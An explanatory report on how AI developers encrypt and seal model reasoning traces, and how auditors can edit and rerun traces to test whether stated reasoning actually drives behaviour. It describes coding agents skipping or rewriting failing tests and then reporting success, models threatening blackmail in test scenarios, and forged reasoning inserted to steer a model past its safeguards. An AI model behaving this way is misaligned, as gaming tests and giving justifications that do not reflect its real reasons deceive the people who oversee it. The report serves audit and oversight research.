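# Protecting AI reasoning traces from tampering while letting independent auditors intervene on them

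## Reasoning traces and why auditors want to change them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while working on a problem, before or between its visible answers and actions. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of lengths from a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) to tens of thousands.

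A model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. Each sentence in the trace becomes part of that text, as the user's question is, and can affect everything that follows. The model has little besides the text to help it judge whether it wrote a sentence itself, so if somebody else inserts one, it generally continues from it. The experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) relies on this. The researchers place a hint at the start of the trace, let the model continue, and compare its answers with those it gives to the same question without the hint. Because the question stays the same, they can attribute a change in the answers to the inserted reasoning.

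### How a conversation travels

Most customers of the large AI companies don't have a copy of the model. Their software sends requests to the developer's servers through an API (a programming interface) and receives text back. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that this exchange is stateless by default, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again with every request. Customers may write some of the model's earlier replies themselves, and Claude will treat them as part of the history. But when Claude is using tools, customers must return its reasoning exactly as they received it.

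Reasoning passes between developer and customer because a model that calls a tool partway through a task needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, then requests a weather function with the city's coordinates. The customer's software runs the function and sends back the question, the reasoning, the function request and the temperature, and the model answers. This single question takes two exchanges between customer and developer, and the model needs the reasoning from the first in the second. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, OpenAI measured an improvement of about 3% when the reasoning was sent back too. A coding agent, meaning a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands, may repeat this round trip many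 times within a single task.

The reasoning therefore passes through the customer, though the developer does not want the customer to read it. Anthropic shows customers at most a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw trace, the full text as the model wrote it. The reply also carries an encrypted copy of the raw trace, called a sealed reasoning block, which the customer sends back unread. OpenAI lets customers either carry the history themselves, including the encrypted reasoning, or leave the conversation on OpenAI's servers. The first option exists partly because some organisations have rules against leaving data with a supplier. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, similarly describes these blocks as hidden state that customers can replay but cannot read or modify. OpenAI's hosted models do not expose the raw trace, but its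 open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, do, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

Developers keep traces secret partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. They routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, but a competitor can use the same technique to copy abilities it did not pay to develop. Traces are valuable for this because they contain the method as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's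 traces. OpenAI also cites safety as a reason for showing only summaries.

### The case of the disabled test

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software. One automated test keeps failing. The agent adds a line that skips that test, then reports that the tests pass. Its trace contains the sentence "This test is unreliable" just before the edit.

The case is invented, but *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) collects real examples of this behaviour. In one, an agent commented out a failing assertion (a line stating what the result must be) in code it was supposed to fix. In another, a model replaced the grading program with one that accepts every submission. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", a category that covers changes to tests, assertions, skips and expected outputs.

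The company calls in an auditor to find out whether the sentence caused the edit or only accompanied it. An auditor is any person or body outside the developer, including a government institute, that tests the developer's models or investigates their conduct. If the agent skipped the test because it believed the test was unreliable, it made an error of judgement, and better information about the test might prevent the next one. If it would have skipped any test that kept it from finishing the task, better information will not help, and a supervisor who checks traces for bad intentions will find only a reasonable-sounding excuse.

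The company can easily check whether the test really is unreliable by running it repeatedly on unchanged code. But the sentence could have been decisive or had no effect, whether or not it is true. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes a trace's faithfulness from its correctness. A trace is *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on, even if the trace is wrong.

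Reading the trace cannot show whether the sentence caused the decision to skip, because the same text can arise in two ways. The decision may depend on the sentence. Alternatively, the instruction to get the tests passing may have already made the skip close to certain, and the model may write the sentence because similar justifications usually come before skipped tests in its training text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that reason before they steer a vehicle, distinguishes an action generated *through* the trace from one generated alongside it. The second explanation is plausible because, in the experiments in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), models often settled on an answer before the trace reached it and then kept writing. Asking the agent about its motives would only produce more text with the same weakness.

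An auditor can learn more by intervening, which means changing one part of a trace or its context, running the model again from that point, and comparing the results with unchanged reruns. In this case, the auditor cuts the trace just before the sentence about the unreliable test. The model then writes the continuation many times with the original sentence and many times with a replacement, and the auditor counts how often each group of runs ends with a disabled test. If the two rates are about equal, the sentence had little effect, but if the agent mostly repairs the code once the sentence is gone, the sentence influenced the outcome.

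The repetition is necessary because models choose tokens partly at random, so a single rerun might differ from the original by chance. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is likewise an inadequate basis for causal claims, because it is only one of many the model could have written after the same prompt. They reran models that had threatened blackmail in a test scenario and found that the models' stated wish to survive had little effect on the decision to blackmail.

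The auditor could also leave the trace alone and change the context before it, for example by adding a log in which the test fails only when the code is broken. If the agent reads the log but still calls the test unreliable and skips it, its decision probably did not depend on evidence about reliability. However, the model may write a deleted thought again a few lines later, or ignore a replacement that does not resemble its own writing. A rerun also measures what the agent tends to do from a given point, so the auditor still has to infer what happened in the original run.

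### What "integrity" can mean

A developer who rejects altered traces may say that it is protecting their integrity. That word often covers four separate guarantees.

| Property | What it guarantees | How it could fail in the disabled-test case |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the trace | A competitor collects the agent's reasoning and trains a model on it |
| Authenticity | The model wrote the trace | Somebody composes the sentence about the test and passes it off as the agent's |
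| Integrity | Nobody has changed the trace since | Somebody replaces "inconvenient" with "unreliable" |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | An earlier passage, in which the agent calls the test sound, has disappeared |

They are easy to confuse because developers enforce them together. Anthropic withholds the raw trace, uses the encrypted copy to verify that Claude generated the reasoning, and forbids customers from editing, rearranging or partly dropping the reasoning in the latest reply. On its newer models, a prefix check also tests whether a reasoning block was returned with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The completeness rule is looser than the others. When no tool is in use, customers may leave out reasoning from earlier turns, but not a block between two that they keep.

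A trace can nevertheless have some of these guarantees without the others. If a developer published a digitally signed trace, it would have authenticity and integrity but no confidentiality. If a forger locked an invented trace in a safe, it would stay intact but would not be authentic. None of the four properties concerns faithfulness, so a trace with all of them may still contain an idle sentence.

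The guarantees may protect the model, among other things. A model tends to continue from inserted reasoning as if it had written it, so a user who could write into the trace might add that the model has already checked a dangerous request and found it harmless. Even genuine reasoning can do damage in the wrong place, and *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* warns builders of chat applications to stop users from inserting sealed blocks into a conversation.

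The other candidate is the record of what happened, which more parties might tamper with. In the billing case, the customer might want to shift blame onto the agent, and the developer might want to hide a fault in its product. The agent itself could alter its logs as easily as it altered the test, if it can write to the folder that holds them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that findings about an incident have to survive a challenge in court or before a regulator, which requires integrity, reproducibility and a documented chain of custody. A sealed block helps protect the record from the customer but offers little protection from the developer, who makes and checks the seal and could therefore seal a different trace just as validly.

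### What an auditor may be allowed to do

Auditors' powers over a model divide in a similar way. An auditor may be able to read traces, run the model, edit traces or their context, or inspect the model's internals (the numerical states from which it computes each token). A developer can grant some of these powers and refuse the others.

In the billing case, an auditor who can only read the trace sees just the sentence. An auditor who can run the model can repeat the task and see how often the agent disables the test and how often the sentence comes first. Even if the two always occurred together, pressure to finish the task could be causing both. An auditor who can edit the trace can check this by comparing runs with and without the sentence. Access to the model's internals provides a different kind of evidence, since its numerical states may show that it had already chosen to disable the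 test before it wrote the justification.

Existing classifications of access divide the field somewhat differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor designs inputs and studies outputs, from grey-box access, which gives limited access to the system's inner workings, and white-box access, which gives full access to them. It adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks the first three levels down into specific methods. It lists viewing raw traces under black-box access and changing internal states under white-box access, but has no separate entry for editing a trace. Under the 2024 definition, editing a trace should count as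 black-box access, since a trace is text that goes into the model. However, an auditor with black-box access to a hosted model may be able to read a full trace but not change it.

An investigator's powers depend on their position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it has the logs and prompts and can replay the components it controls, while the provider can examine the model. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so it reaches a conclusion with much lower confidence. In the billing case, the customer has the code, the record of the agent's actions and sealed blocks it cannot open. The developer has the model and the key to those blocks. The auditor starts with only what the customer and developer agree to provide.

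A developer can keep reasoning traces from competitors while still giving auditors access to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information", with the sensitive material kept private and the conclusions made public. A developer can also preserve an unaltered record while auditors edit a copy. Editing is harder to reconcile with the checks that protect the model from forged reasoning, because they reject any trace that differs from what the model wrote, including one an auditor has deliberately changed. Nothing in the altered text shows whether an attacker or an auditor sent it, so a developer that wants to block attackers and admit auditors needs some other way to tell them apart.

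## How developers hide reasoning and detect changes to it

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, returned its full reasoning trace to customers, apart from passages that Anthropic encrypted for safety reasons. The Claude 4 models instead return a summary of the trace and an encrypted copy of it, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells Claude. Since then, Anthropic has given customers less to read and placed more conditions on what they send back.

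### What the customer can read

Anthropic explains that a second model writes the summary of the trace and that the model doing the task never receives it, so the summary cannot affect the rest of the work. In the billing case, a customer who reads that the agent "judged the test unreliable" is reading the second model's paraphrase. Anthropic says the summary keeps the key ideas, but it may lose the exact wording or the order of thoughts that an investigator cares about. Customers pay for every token of the raw trace, so they can estimate its length from the bill, but the billed token count does not match the text they can see.

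On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, customers get even the summary only if they ask for it. Otherwise, the reply contains a reasoning block with an empty text field and the encrypted copy. Anthropic presents this mainly as a gain in speed, because the visible answer starts to arrive sooner when the server does not send a summary first. If a customer fills in the empty field before returning the block, the server ignores the added text and uses the encrypted copy.

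Some newer models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has found why a login token expires and is about to edit the file responsible. Customers can choose to see these updates while the reasoning stays hidden, but they receive a summary of each one and the full version only in encrypted form.

When Anthropic redacts part of a trace for safety, the reply carries a separate block with encrypted data and no readable text. The customer has to return this block too, since the model may need the redacted passage to continue. Anthropic warns that software that looks only for ordinary reasoning blocks will lose the redacted ones and break tasks that use tools.

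A customer could also ask Claude to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer. Several newer models may refuse, and the server labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals on 24 September 2026 because it measured few false positives in this category, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

### From generation to return

Suppose the billing agent has written its reasoning, including the sentence "This test is unreliable", and asks to edit the test file. Anthropic's server encrypts the raw reasoning and sends it to the customer's software with the edit request. When the software returns the conversation, the server checks the encrypted block, decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the text the model continues from.

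Encryption alone would hide the trace without protecting it from changes. With many common ciphers, each bit of the encrypted text corresponds to one bit of the original. A customer who guessed where the word "unreliable" stood could flip the right bits and turn it into another word of the same length, without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag, a short value that depends on the secret key and on every bit of the encrypted text. The server computes

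(C, T) = Enc(K, N, A, P)

where P is the raw trace, K is the secret key, N is a number that the server uses only once with that key, and A is any accompanying data that should stay readable but unchanged. The results are the encrypted text C and the tag T. When the block returns, the server works out what the tag should be and decrypts the text only if the two tags match. Against a tag of 128 bits, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

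Anthropic calls the field that holds the encrypted trace a "signature". In cryptography, that word normally means a value that the signer makes with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check, and it doesn't hide anything. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published in May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green found that the field grows and shrinks with the amount of thinking, as an encrypted trace would, whereas signatures usually have a fixed length. His changes were rejected when he altered any of the protected parts or swapped one for its counterpart from another block. One part was 64 bytes long, the size of a common type of signature, but Green's tests suggested that it was not one. Another was 12 bytes long, the usual length of the nonce (N) in two standard forms of authenticated encryption.

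This is an inference about Anthropic's design, since Green worked from outside the company, but Anthropic's description of the field as an encrypted copy of the reasoning supports it. Anyone could check a published trace against a real signature, but only someone with the secret key can check a sealed block, so an auditor has to ask the developer whether the block is genuine.

Green guessed that OpenAI's blocks use Fernet, a public format in which each token begins with a version number and an unencrypted timestamp. A sample block in OpenAI's guide of 11 May 2025 fits this guess, since decoding it as a Fernet token gives a time of 22:27 UTC that day. Neither company's encryption hides the length of a trace, and Green showed that length and response time can leak information about what a model was reasoning over.

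### Why the customer carries the block

A developer could avoid all this by keeping traces on its own servers and giving customers an identifier for each piece of reasoning. OpenAI does this by default. The customer's next request only needs to include that identifier or refer to the whole previous response.

Some customers' rules forbid OpenAI from storing the model's reasoning. These customers store the reasoning themselves in encrypted form, which they cannot read, and send it back to OpenAI for the next reply. OpenAI decrypts it in memory, never writes it to disk, and discards it after producing the reply. It encrypts any new reasoning immediately and sends it to the customer.

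Customers also want to move conversations. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI would not supply encrypted copies of responses it was storing. Without them, the customer could not move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days.

The privacy reason carries less weight for Anthropic's newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers of both models must accept 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is an equally capable version for organisations that Anthropic has verified. Since 2 November, Anthropic has also let customers leave a conversation thread on its servers and send only the new messages, but a thread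 expires five minutes after the last request. An agent can work this way in the middle of a task, but a customer who returns the next morning still needs a full copy of the conversation, including the sealed blocks.

### Preserved thinking

A valid tag shows that a block is intact, but not that it has been returned to the conversation that produced it. Earlier schemes accepted sealed blocks in other conversations, and Green urged both companies to stop this. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, but on 1 September 2026 it introduced restrictions called preserved thinking. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* explains the company's reasons, and a technical page with the same title gives the detailed rules.

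The main restriction is the prefix check, which fails if the customer has changed anything in a block's prefix: the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the model), the tools or an earlier message. Customers may still add to the end of a conversation, because this doesn't change the prefix of any existing block.

A standard way to build such a check is to use the accompanying data A in authenticated encryption. If the server included a fingerprint of the prefix in A, changing the prefix would make the tag fail. Anthropic's system seems to test the prefix separately. On some older accounts, the server can report that a block has failed the check and still pass it to the model, so it must be able to open a block whose prefix has changed. Its error message can also identify the first message that differs, which would not be possible with only a single fingerprint of the whole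 conversation.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1, it applied by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because the company saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The same cut-off applied to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which came out over the following weeks. Anthropic extended the check to every account with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

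When a request fails the check, the customer gets an error by default. The customer can instead tell the server to drop the affected blocks, and the model then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends keeping the error where a mismatch could only come from a bug. It describes dropping blocks as a stopgap, since a model that has lost its earlier reasoning may write many more tokens to make up for it.

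Anthropic also restricts which models can use a block. Fable 5.2 can use reasoning from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. The company says such limits are a way to keep the reasoning of advanced models from less capable ones with weaker safeguards. If a customer switches to a model that cannot use a block, the server leaves it out of the request without returning an error or charging for it, and uses it again if the customer switches back.

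The third tie is to the account that produced the block. If an unrelated account sends the block back, the server drops it without an error. This tie began with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and also covers Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but not Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same parent organisation, so a company can move work between departments. The tie limits what a leaked transcript can expose and makes transcripts less useful to a distiller who opens new accounts after a ban. Anthropic may also leave out blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

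### One conversation, several changes

Suppose the agent in the billing case runs on Fable 5.2 and the conversation contains three sealed blocks. The agent wrote the first before running the tests, the second before disabling one test, and the third before reporting that the tests pass. When the company asks a follow-up question, its software sends the whole conversation back. The table draws on the rules above and on Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, a guide to error messages.

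| What the company changes | What the server does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from adding the new question | Accepts the request and gives the model all three blocks |
| Adds an instruction at the end of the conversation | Accepts the request and gives the model all three blocks |
| Alters one character inside the second block | Returns an error, even if the company has chosen dropping |
| Rewords the original request to fix the bug | Returns an error, or drops all three blocks |
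| Adds a tool to the original list | Returns an error, or drops all three blocks |
| Replaces the test results that the agent read after the first block | Returns an error, or drops the second and third blocks |
| Removes the second block but keeps the third | Returns an error, because an earlier block is missing |
| Removes the second and third blocks | Accepts the request and gives the model the first block |
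| Sends the conversation to Opus 5.5 | Accepts the request but drops all three blocks |
| Sends it from an unrelated account | Accepts the request but drops all three blocks |

An altered block and an altered prefix produce different errors. If a block has been altered, its tag no longer matches and the server can't recover trustworthy reasoning from it. If only the prefix has changed, the blocks are still genuine but no longer match their context, so they can be dropped. How much reasoning the model loses depends on where the change occurs. New test results invalidate only the blocks that follow them, while a new tool list invalidates every block because it comes before all of them.

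When the server drops a reasoning block, the visible text and actions around it remain. If the company replaces the test results and lets the server drop the later blocks, the agent can still see that it disabled the test, but it no longer has its original reasons and may make up new ones. This is one way the check hinders experiments that an auditor would want to run.

Honest customers have had to change their software too. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, which Anthropic thinks is probably the most common reason customers need to adapt. A summary followed only by a new message passes the check. If the program also keeps recent replies word for word, the blocks in those replies now follow a different prefix and fail. Programs that insert a reminder for one turn and then delete it have the same problem. Anthropic accepts that such edits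 can be legitimate and offers substitutes, including summaries made on its own servers, reminders that expire without the customer deleting them, and tool changes placed partway through a conversation. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, tells its customers that enforcement depends on which provider handles their request.

A fault in the seal can also stop legitimate work. On 23 January 2026, before preserved thinking existed, Anthropic's servers wrongly rejected blocks that customers had moved between its own platform and those of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers to keep each conversation on one platform until engineers fixed the problem. Even after the fix, blocks from the affected hours could still cause errors on other platforms.

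### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google use sealed blocks mainly to keep a model's reasoning available during a task. OpenAI calls its version encrypted reasoning items. According to its May 2025 guide, its servers discarded reasoning from earlier turns. Recent Claude models keep reasoning from all earlier turns by default, so a Claude conversation accumulates many more blocks that a later edit could invalidate. OpenAI's guide describes no equivalent of the prefix check, but Green found that OpenAI does reject altered blocks.

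Google also returns encrypted reasoning, in blocks it calls thought signatures. Every thinking step in its newer programming interface must include one, even when the model barely reasoned, but a readable summary is optional, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google can attach a signature directly to a function call, its term for a request to use a tool, whereas Anthropic returns reasoning as a separate block. If Gemini 3 calls several functions at once, only the first call has a signature.

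Google's *Thought Signatures* limits strict checking to function calls in the current turn. Suppose a user asks Gemini to check a flight and book a taxi if it is late. Gemini first calls the flight service and then the taxi service, and the customer must return the signatures from both calls before Gemini can confirm the booking. If either is missing, the server returns an error. Once the user sends a new message, a new turn begins and Google stops checking the old signatures. A missing signature on ordinary text never causes an error, though Google warns that the answers may get worse.

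Google also documents a way to skip the check. A customer may need to give Gemini a history containing function calls that Gemini never made, perhaps because another company's model made them. Google strongly discourages this but provides two placeholder values that customers can use in place of a signature. Publishing these values would make little sense if the check existed to stop forgery. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says the purpose of returning the signatures is to improve Gemini's performance when it calls functions. Anthropic also mentions practical benefits, such as cheaper requests when the start of a conversation stays the same, but names distillation as the reason for the prefix check.

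### The argument for withholding traces

Developers give four reasons for hiding traces and rejecting changes to them: traces are valuable for distillation, distilled models may lack safeguards, forged reasoning could steer a model, and traces may contain private or unsafe text. Each reason has some merit, but they justify different protections.

Anthropic says that distillers especially want its models' thinking, and that they often alter earlier turns of a conversation in their campaigns. Hiding the trace cannot stop distillation, because a competitor can still train on Claude's answers, code and tool calls, or ask Claude to explain a finished answer, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing. Summaries of the trace may also help the competitor if, as Anthropic says, they keep the key ideas. The protections therefore make copying harder and more expensive, though Anthropic's announcement does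 not estimate by how much. A developer cannot hide the reasoning of a model that people run on their own computers, so OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, whose raw traces anyone can read, does little to undercut the case for secrecy.

Anthropic's second claim is that a copied model can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards that limit Claude's use in cyberattacks or weapons development. Safeguards such as request filters and bans on abusive accounts are part of Anthropic's service, and a distiller has no reason to reproduce them. But the distiller could add its own safeguards, and a laboratory unwilling to do so could build an unsafe model without Claude. The danger depends on how much sooner or more cheaply distillation gives such a laboratory a dangerous ability. The only reason this gives for withholding traces from an auditor who doesn't intend to train a model is that the auditor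 might leak them.

The third reason is that forged reasoning could persuade a model that it had already approved a harmful request. But the customer can already influence the model through its instructions and tool results, so showing how much the seal adds would require evidence that forged reasoning works better than these routes. The case for the seal is stronger when the attacker is not the customer. A member of the public using a company's chat service has no right to rewrite its instructions, but could use a forged trace to get around them. Authenticated encryption alone is enough to stop forged text, so the prefix check is needed only to catch genuine reasoning placed in a changed context.

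The fourth reason is privacy and safety. A model working through medical records may repeat them in its trace, and someone who shares the transcript couldn't tell, because the trace is encrypted. The trace's tie to an account reduces that risk. But most of the private text in a trace probably comes from the customer's own files and messages, and encryption stops the customer from finding it. Anthropic therefore tells customers who delete secrets or personal data from a conversation to remove every reasoning block after the first place the data appears. A customer who could read the trace might need to remove only one sentence. For safety, a developer can hide only the dangerous passages and publish the rest, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

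All these measures also serve commercial secrecy. A distiller can undersell Anthropic whether or not the copy is safe. Sealed reasoning also makes it harder for customers to leave, because those who move a long task to another company's model lose the reasoning they have paid for. The stated reasons may still be sincere, since the same copying could hurt both public safety and Anthropic's revenue, but outsiders cannot infer the strength of the safety case from how strict the protections are. Anthropic applies the prefix check to every organisation that uses Mythos 5.2, even though it vets them all before giving them access.

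## Intervening on a reasoning trace: methods and evidence

An intervention compares two groups of reruns that share everything up to one point in the trace. Write c for the context (the instructions, tools and earlier messages), s₁ to sₙ for the steps of the trace, and Y for the outcome. In the billing case, Y is 1 if a run ends with a disabled test and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor picks step k, the sentence "This test is unreliable", and a replacement s′. The model then writes everything after step k afresh, many times with each version, which gives estimates of two probabilities:

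p₁ = P(Y = 1 | c, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖ)

p₀ = P(Y = 1 | c, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, s′)

The effect of the sentence, relative to that replacement, is p₁ − p₀. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes the replacement as do(sₖ = s′), a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The "do" marks a value the investigator sets rather than observes. Because both groups have the same earlier text, any difference between them can come only from the replaced step and chance.

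The auditor has to compare edited reruns with unchanged reruns, not with the original run. The company called in the auditor because the original run went wrong, so that run's outcome was fixed before the experiment began. If 40 of 100 unchanged reruns disable the test and 40 of 100 edited reruns do too, the edit has had no effect, even though most of the edited reruns differ from the original run.

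Some researchers measure probabilities directly instead of counting outcomes. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and calculate

score = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

where q is the question, a is the model's original answer, and r and r′ are the original and changed traces. A score of 1 means that the original answer has become about 2.7 times less likely. This method needs access to the model's token probabilities and works best with short answers. An agent can disable a test in many different ways, so the billing auditor would have to count.

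### Kinds of change

Auditors can change a trace in several ways, and each tests something slightly different.

| Change | Example in the billing case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Remove the sentence about the test | Whether the agent needs the sentence at that point |
| Corrupting | Write "This test is reliable" | Whether the agent follows a step that contradicts its own |
| Paraphrasing | Write "This test can't be relied on" | Whether the wording matters when the meaning stays the same |
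| Inserting | Add "Skipping the test would hide the fault" | Whether a new thought can redirect the agent |
| Resampling | Let the agent write a new sentence, and keep versions that don't call the test unreliable | What the agent does after another thought it could plausibly have had |
| Changing the context | Add a log in which the test fails only when the code is broken | Whether the decision depends on the evidence, inside or outside the trace |

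The auditor must also decide what to do with the steps that follow the change. Regenerating them, as in the definition above, lets the agent react to the new text but also lets it repair the damage. Keeping the original steps prevents a repair, but those steps may repeat what the auditor removed. Cutting them shows how well the model can answer from what came before. Swaroop and colleagues tried all three on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP benchmark. Before any special training, the average scores were 1.04 with regenerated steps, 2.05 with the original steps kept, and 2.91 with the step and everything after it cut. For the same model, then, the original answer typically became about 3, 8 or 18 times less likely, depending on how the later steps were treated. Two audits are therefore comparable only if they treat those steps the same way.

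Lanham and colleagues established many of the methods for intervening on a reasoning trace in 2023, when they cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes (Pan and Pan, 2026, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*).

Any edit could disturb a model, whatever the edit says. A placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the meaning, controls for this. Suppose the agent disables the test in 40% of reruns with its original sentence, 35% with a paraphrase and 20% with a sentence that calls the test sound. The contradiction lowers the rate by 20 points, but the paraphrase alone lowers it by 5, so the remaining 15 are a better estimate of the effect of the claim about the test. Pan and Pan include a placebo version of each of their tasks, and Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought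 Reasoning*, use paraphrased steps as controls. Paraphrases need care, because a program that rewrites sentences might replace "unreliable" with "inconvenient", which gives a very different reason for skipping a test.

### How far answers depend on traces

Published experiments show that, even within one model, some answers depend heavily on the trace and others hardly at all. Ye and colleagues corrupted one step of a trace, cut everything after it, and measured the change in the model's confidence, defined as the gap between its scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. A result of 100 means the corruption closed the gap completely, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative result means it widened the gap.

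The study covered three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 100 items from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, Llama and DeepSeek scored about 96 and Gemma scored 61. On PrOntoQA, where models reason about invented creatures from stated rules, DeepSeek scored 84, Llama 21 and Gemma −52. Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, so its traces looked like successful reasoning, but its answers did not depend on them in the expected way.

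Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", 70 to 85% of the way through a trace, after which further steps contribute little. Their detailed results are less uniform, with the most influential step ranging from the fifth of eight in one combination of model and task to the last of sixteen in two others. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one that earlier steps made redundant. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a sentence, such as the one just before the edit in the billing case, because it comes late in a trace.

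In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a whole argument instead of changing a single step. They used 7,186 questions from seven kinds of task, including law, mathematics and code. For each question, they had an OpenAI model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They then placed the argument at the start of the trace and let 12 open models continue. They counted only questions where the argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached without it. An output counted as faithful if the model's reasoning and answer agreed both with and without the argument, and if the argument changed the model's conclusion in the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful.

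Most of the failures behind that figure were inconsistencies, in which a model went along with the flawed argument and then gave a different answer without explaining the change. A model would also fail if it spotted the error, explained it and returned to its original answer, because its conclusion would not have changed. This is good behaviour in most settings, and an auditor would want to count it separately. The figure therefore does not mean that half of all traces have no effect on the answer.

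The difference in definitions also explains an apparent conflict about mathematics. In RFEval, models passed on 28% of mathematical questions and 24% of coding questions, against 70% of legal ones, yet corrupting arithmetic steps had large effects on all three of Ye and colleagues' models. Arithmetic depends on intermediate results, so an error lowers a model's confidence in the answer unless the model can repair it. When it can, it often does so without mentioning the error, and RFEval counts that as unfaithful. Coding agents may also silently repair inserted reasoning, which is a reason for caution if an inserted sentence has no effect in the billing case.

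In Project Ariadne, Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step in traces from an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Another model then judged how similar the new answers were to the old ones. The answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of cases overall, with rates of 96% for science, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one example, the agent had to start from a denial that humans cause climate change and still gave almost the same answer.

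Khanzadeh describes such reasoning as theatre, but these experiments don't establish that. The agent often detected the contradiction in later steps and returned to the true statement. An agent that rejects a false statement may still have relied on the true one it replaced. The sample size is also unclear. Khanzadeh mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another, and the three percentages would need at least 40 traces in total. The contrast between facts and calculation is plausible, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

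Training can change how much a model depends on its trace. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same models and found that adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers, lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for one model and from 61% to 51% for another. Swaroop and colleagues trained three small models on traces in which a changed step had altered what followed. This raised the models' average scores on a related measure by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3 on two arithmetic benchmarks. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from one version of a model holds for the next, or that a closed model would behave like an open one.

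### Choosing which runs to study

Researchers often study only traces that lead to correct answers, as Ye and colleagues did, so that failures to solve the task don't complicate the result. Pan and Pan show that this selection can inflate the estimate. They gave models arithmetic tasks, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the models' answers changed to match. They made the change in a fresh copy of the task rather than in the model's own trace, so their experiment is more about the statistical effects of selection than about how models use traces.

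GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, gave the right new answer in 50.7% of 1,000 tasks. Among tasks where it had also answered the original version correctly, the rate was 58.1%, a gap of 7.4 points with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Among the remaining tasks, it was about 43%. The gap follows an exact formula:

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

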